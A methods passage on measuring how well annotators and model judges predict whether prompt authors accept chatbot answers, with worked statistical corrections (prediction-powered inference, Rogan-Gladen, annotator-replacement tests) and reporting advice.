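Many authors won't reply. Suppose a project invites 1,000 authors, 400 reply, and 62% of those accept the answer they got. The true rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 25%, if none of the other 600 would have accepted theirs, to 85%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is likely, but the replies alone can't rule them out.

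If the project has permission, annotators can also judge the answers that went to people who didn't reply. It is reassuring if they accept these about as often as the answers to people who did reply, although annotators can't detect differences that only the authors know about. The project can then compare the replies with its full log of prompts. If health questions make up 10% of the log but only 5% of the replies, it can give each health reply about twice the weight. Weighting doesn't help if people volunteer their mild health questions and hold back the embarrassing ones.

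### How much agreement is possible

Even a perfect annotator can't always match authors who change their minds. Suppose an author has a settled preference between two answers, and each of their votes independently matches it with probability p. Two votes agree when both match the settled preference or neither does. If r is the share of votes that authors repeat, then

p² + (1 − p)² = r, so p = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

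With the 68% repeat rate from the three-day retest, p is 0.80. An annotator who always knew the author's settled preference would therefore match a single vote 80% of the time, which is the ceiling for the annotator's score.

It also changes how to read lower scores. An annotator who identifies the settled preference with probability q will match a vote with probability

0.80q + 0.20(1 − q)

If the annotator matches 65% of votes, q is 0.75. The annotator understands authors better than the raw score suggests, because some mismatches are the authors' mistakes.

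The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Authors are equally consistent on every pair. If they aren't, the ceiling is lower. In the extreme case, they would always repeat their choice on 36% of pairs and toss a coin on the rest. They would still repeat 68% of their votes, but a perfect annotator would match only 68% of them. The ceiling is therefore somewhere between 68% and 80%.
- Authors don't remember their first vote. If they do, they will look more consistent than they are, and the calculated ceiling will be too high.
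- Their preferences don't really change between votes. If they do, the ceiling for the first vote will be too low.
- Annotators don't share the authors' slips. If both are drawn to long answers, annotators can score above the ceiling without understanding the authors any better.
- Every vote picks a side. The retest allowed "about the same," so the formula fits it only roughly.

The retest's wide confidence interval, about 57% to 77%, would put the upper end of the ceiling anywhere between 69% and 87%.

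The ceiling can be higher than the repeat rate, though the two are easy to confuse. The researchers trained a model that predicted participants' strong preferences 72.8% of the time, and described this as approaching the 73.9% repeat rate for those preferences. But under the assumptions above, that repeat rate implies a ceiling between 74% and 85%, so their model could be anywhere from about 1 to 12 points below the ceiling.

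### Correcting an annotator's score

Once prompt authors have judged some of the answers, a project can use their judgments to correct the annotators' overall result. Prediction-powered inference does this by combining a small set of trusted labels with a large set of cheaper, less accurate ones. Statisticians developed it for predictions by machine-learning models, but it works the same way for labels from human annotators.

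Suppose annotators judge 10,000 answers and accept 72%. Authors and annotators both judge another 400 answers, drawn at random from the same pool:

| | Annotator accepts | Annotator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author accepts | 216 (54%) | 32 (8%) | 248 (62%) |
| Author rejects | 68 (17%) | 84 (21%) | 152 (38%) |
| Total | 284 (71%) | 116 (29%) | 400 |

On these 400, annotators are too generous by 71 − 62 = 9 percentage points. The simple correction subtracts 9 points from the 72%, giving an estimate that authors would accept 63%.

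That removes the annotators' bias but doesn't make the estimate more precise. Its standard error, roughly how far such an estimate typically falls from the truth, is about 2.5 points. The 400 author labels alone give 62% with a standard error of 2.4 points, so the project would have done slightly better to ignore the annotators.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the annotators' labels a weight w:

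estimate = authors' rate on the 400 + w × (annotators' rate on the 10,000 − annotators' rate on the 400)

A weight of 1 gives the simple correction and a weight of 0 ignores the annotators. The best weight depends on how closely the two sets of labels move together:

w = covariance / [(1 + 400/10,000) × variance of the annotators' labels]

The covariance is how much more often both accept than they would by chance, or 0.54 − 0.62 × 0.71 = 0.0998. The variance is about 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016. This makes w about 0.48, and the estimate is 62 + 0.48 × (72 − 71), or about 62.5%.

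| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators alone | 72% | 0.4 points |
| Authors alone | 62% | 2.4 points |
| Simple correction | 63% | 2.5 points |
| Weighted correction | 62.5% | 2.2 points |

The annotators' own figure has by far the smallest standard error, but it is off by much more than that. With the weighted correction, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 67%. Matching that precision with author labels alone would take about 500 of them, so the 10,000 annotator labels add as much precision as roughly 100 extra author labels. The first 2,000 annotator labels would have provided about 80% of that gain.

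#### Why 75% agreement buys so little

Authors and annotators agree on 75% of the 400 answers, but they would agree on 55% by chance because both accept most answers, so Cohen's kappa is only 0.44. An annotator's label is informative but leaves a lot of uncertainty about the author's judgment. The chance that the author accepts an answer is 62% before we see the annotator's label, 76% if the annotator accepts it, and 28% if the annotator rejects it.

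What matters for the correction is the correlation between the two sets of labels, here about 0.45. Even with unlimited annotator labels, the correction multiplies the value of the author labels by at most

1 / (1 − correlation²)

At a correlation of 0.45, the limit is a factor of about 1.26, so 400 author labels could be worth at most about 500. At 0.9, they could be worth at most about 2,100. A project with a low correlation should therefore improve its annotators' briefing or pay for more author labels before buying more annotator labels.

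The correlation can be low even when agreement looks respectable. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched human preferences on 68.34% of comparisons between chatbots, but the correlation was 0.18. At that level, adding the model's labels would make 400 human labels worth at most about 414. The same agreement would have meant a correlation of about 0.37 if humans and the model had each chosen both options equally often. A project should therefore calculate the correlation instead of guessing it from agreement.

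A team can sometimes get more information from the labels it already has. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping a model judge's probabilities, instead of only its top choice, can affect how much the correction helps. With human annotators, a team could similarly record that two out of three accepted an answer.

#### The author labels must be a random sample

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, assume that the items with trusted labels are chosen at random. In the example, annotators accepted 71% of the answers that prompt authors judged and 72% of the others, as we would expect from a random sample. But if dissatisfied authors tend not to reply, the corrected estimate will be too high, and the confidence interval won't account for that error.

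The formula also fails if the project mainly sends authors the answers that annotators disagreed about. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most uses of the method in AI evaluation assume that earlier judgments don't influence which items people judge next. Newer versions don't require this assumption, but they need different calculations.

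### Why each system needs its own author labels

Another method, the Rogan-Gladen correction, uses the annotators' error rates to work backward from their score. In the example, they accept 87% of the answers that authors accept and reject 55% of those that authors reject. The corrected estimate is

(0.72 + 0.55 − 1) / (0.87 + 0.55 − 1) = 0.27 / 0.42, or about 64%

Its standard error is about 4.9 points, twice that of the author labels alone. Dividing by 0.42 magnifies any error in the other numbers, and the magnification grows as annotators get less accurate. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, this method is less precise than even the simple correction.

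Measuring the error rates once and reusing them in the Rogan-Gladen correction for every system can give misleading results, although it saves author labels. The correction's denominator, 0.42 here, is called Youden's J, and it measures how well a judge separates good answers from bad ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that when a model judge graded biology answers, J was 0.38 for one system's answers and 0.09 for another's. In one of the paper's biology comparisons, using the same error rates for both systems ranked the wrong one higher with high confidence. In a simulation from the same paper where J differed by 0.3 between systems, the shared correction did worse than no correction.

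Fiedler's biology questions had known answers, but the same thing could easily happen with users' preferences. Suppose annotators accept 72% of system A's answers and 74% of system B's, and are 9 points too generous to A. If the project subtracts 9 points from both, B wins by 65% to 63%. But B may write cheerful, general answers that annotators overrate. If they are 14 points too generous to B, prompt authors accept 60% of its answers, and A should win by 63% to 60%.

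The project therefore needs author labels for both systems. If the judges choose between two answers instead of accepting or rejecting each one, the project can correct the win rate directly, using a random sample of pairs that authors have judged.

### Testing whether a model can replace annotators

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether a model judge can replace human annotators. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. The test sets aside each annotator in turn and checks whether the model or that annotator agrees more often with the others. The model passes if it does well enough against at least half of the annotators.

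In this form, the test can't show whether the model understands prompt authors. For labels like these, Calderon and colleagues prove that a model would get a perfect score by always predicting the annotators' majority vote. If every annotator picks the general answer about coffee, a model that picks it too will score well, even though the person asking had high blood pressure.

They also describe a version that compares the model and the annotators with a single expert. A project can adapt this by putting each prompt's author in the expert's place. For each annotator, let d be the annotator's match rate with authors minus the model's match rate on the same items. The test statistic is

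t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

where n is the number of items and s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. The allowance ε reflects the model's lower cost, so the model may be slightly less accurate than the annotator and still pass.

Suppose that, out of 200 items, the model alone matches the author on 34, the annotator alone matches on 26, and the two tie on the rest. The annotator's match rate is 4 percentage points lower than the model's, so d is −0.04. With an allowance of 0.10, t is about −3.6 and the model clearly wins. With no allowance, t is about −1.0, which could easily be chance. The project repeats this test for each annotator, adjusts for having run several tests, and counts the model's wins.

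When authors serve as the reference instead of an expert, the project needs many of them, because an expert judges every item but each author judges only a few. The analysis should therefore treat authors, not prompts, as the independent units. Authors' inconsistency also makes real differences look smaller. If their votes match their settled preferences 80% of the time, a 10-point difference between the model and an annotator shrinks to 6 points, and detecting it takes nearly three times as many items.

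The same inconsistency makes the allowance larger than it looks. With an allowance of 10 points on authors' votes, a model could pass even if it was almost 17 points worse at identifying their settled preferences. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.10 when the human annotators are crowd workers, 0.15 when they are skilled and 0.20 when they are experts. In their experiments, nearly every model failed when the allowance was below 0.05 and passed when it was above 0.30. A project should therefore choose and justify its allowance before seeing any results, and use a smaller one if its authors are inconsistent.

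A model can also pass because the annotators do poorly. If annotators match authors 55% of the time and the model matches authors 57% of the time, neither is much use for judging individual answers. The project should publish both match rates with the result. It should also run the test separately for each type of task, because a model may be able to replace annotators on code but not on personal advice.

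### Turning a label into a probability

A project can treat an annotator's "accept" as a probability that the author would accept, rather than as a fact about the author. *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement* (Demeester, Aly and colleagues, 2015) does this for search results with its predicted relevance model. A second assessor judges some of the results, and the model uses the disagreements to estimate how likely a random user is to find a result relevant, given the first assessor's label.

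The table shows their estimates for web pages in a 2013 search evaluation. The first column of percentages applies to users who want only the best results, and the second to users who are satisfied with any relevant page.

| Assessor's label | Chance that another assessor gives the top label | Chance that another assessor finds the page at all relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 53% | 93% |
| Highly relevant | 27% | 88% |
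| Minimally relevant | 4% | 46% |
| Not relevant | 1% | 8% |

A search engine's score is then the number of results a random user would be expected to find relevant. This avoids giving each label an arbitrary number of points. A highly relevant page counts about half as much as a top-rated page for demanding users, and almost as much for easily satisfied users.

These probabilities describe how assessors disagree with each other, and Demeester and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may disagree with users differently. If assessors make the same mistakes, the model will be too confident. A chatbot project should therefore get the second judgment from the prompt's author.

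Among the 400 answers in the earlier example, authors accept 76% of those that annotators accept and 28% of those that annotators reject. Applying these rates to the 7,200 accepted and 2,800 rejected answers predicts that authors would accept about 6,250 of the 10,000, or 62.5%. This estimate matches the weighted correction because, as Chen and colleagues show, the two approaches are equivalent for yes-or-no labels in large samples.

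The probabilities are also useful for individual answers. An accepted answer has about a one in four chance of disappointing the person who wrote the prompt, so a project could send the most important accepted answers to the prompt writers for a second review.

But the probabilities shouldn't be carried over to other kinds of prompts. In a set of Japanese searches, another assessor repeated a top label 77% of the time when the searcher wanted a particular website and about half the time when the searcher wanted information. Demeester and colleagues also got higher probabilities when they used results from better search engines. They recommend spreading the second judgments over many topics instead of judging a few topics completely.

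### What to report

Readers can't interpret a figure such as "72% accepted" without knowing whose acceptance it measures. The table shows what a project should state, using the invented example above and assuming the four task types are equally common.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Who judged | 400 authors each judged one answer to their own prompt within an hour of asking. A trained annotator judged the same answers, and annotators alone judged 10,000 more. |
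| The question | "Would you accept this answer?" for authors, and "Would the person who asked accept this answer?" for annotators. |
| What they saw | Annotators saw the prompt and any earlier messages, but not the author's judgment or the system's name. |
| Who is missing | The project invited 1,000 authors, and 600 didn't reply or didn't let annotators see their prompts. |
| Gap by type of task | Annotators matched authors on 86% of factual questions, 80% of code, 74% of practical writing and 60% of personal advice. Each figure is uncertain by 7 to 10 points. |
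| Direction of the gap | On the shared answers, annotators accepted 71% and authors 62%. |
| Ceiling | Of 80 authors who judged again three days later, 84% repeated their judgment, so a perfect annotator would match between 84% and 91% of authors' judgments. |
| Corrected result | Authors would accept about 62.5% of answers (95% confidence interval 58% to 67%), assuming that those who replied are typical. |
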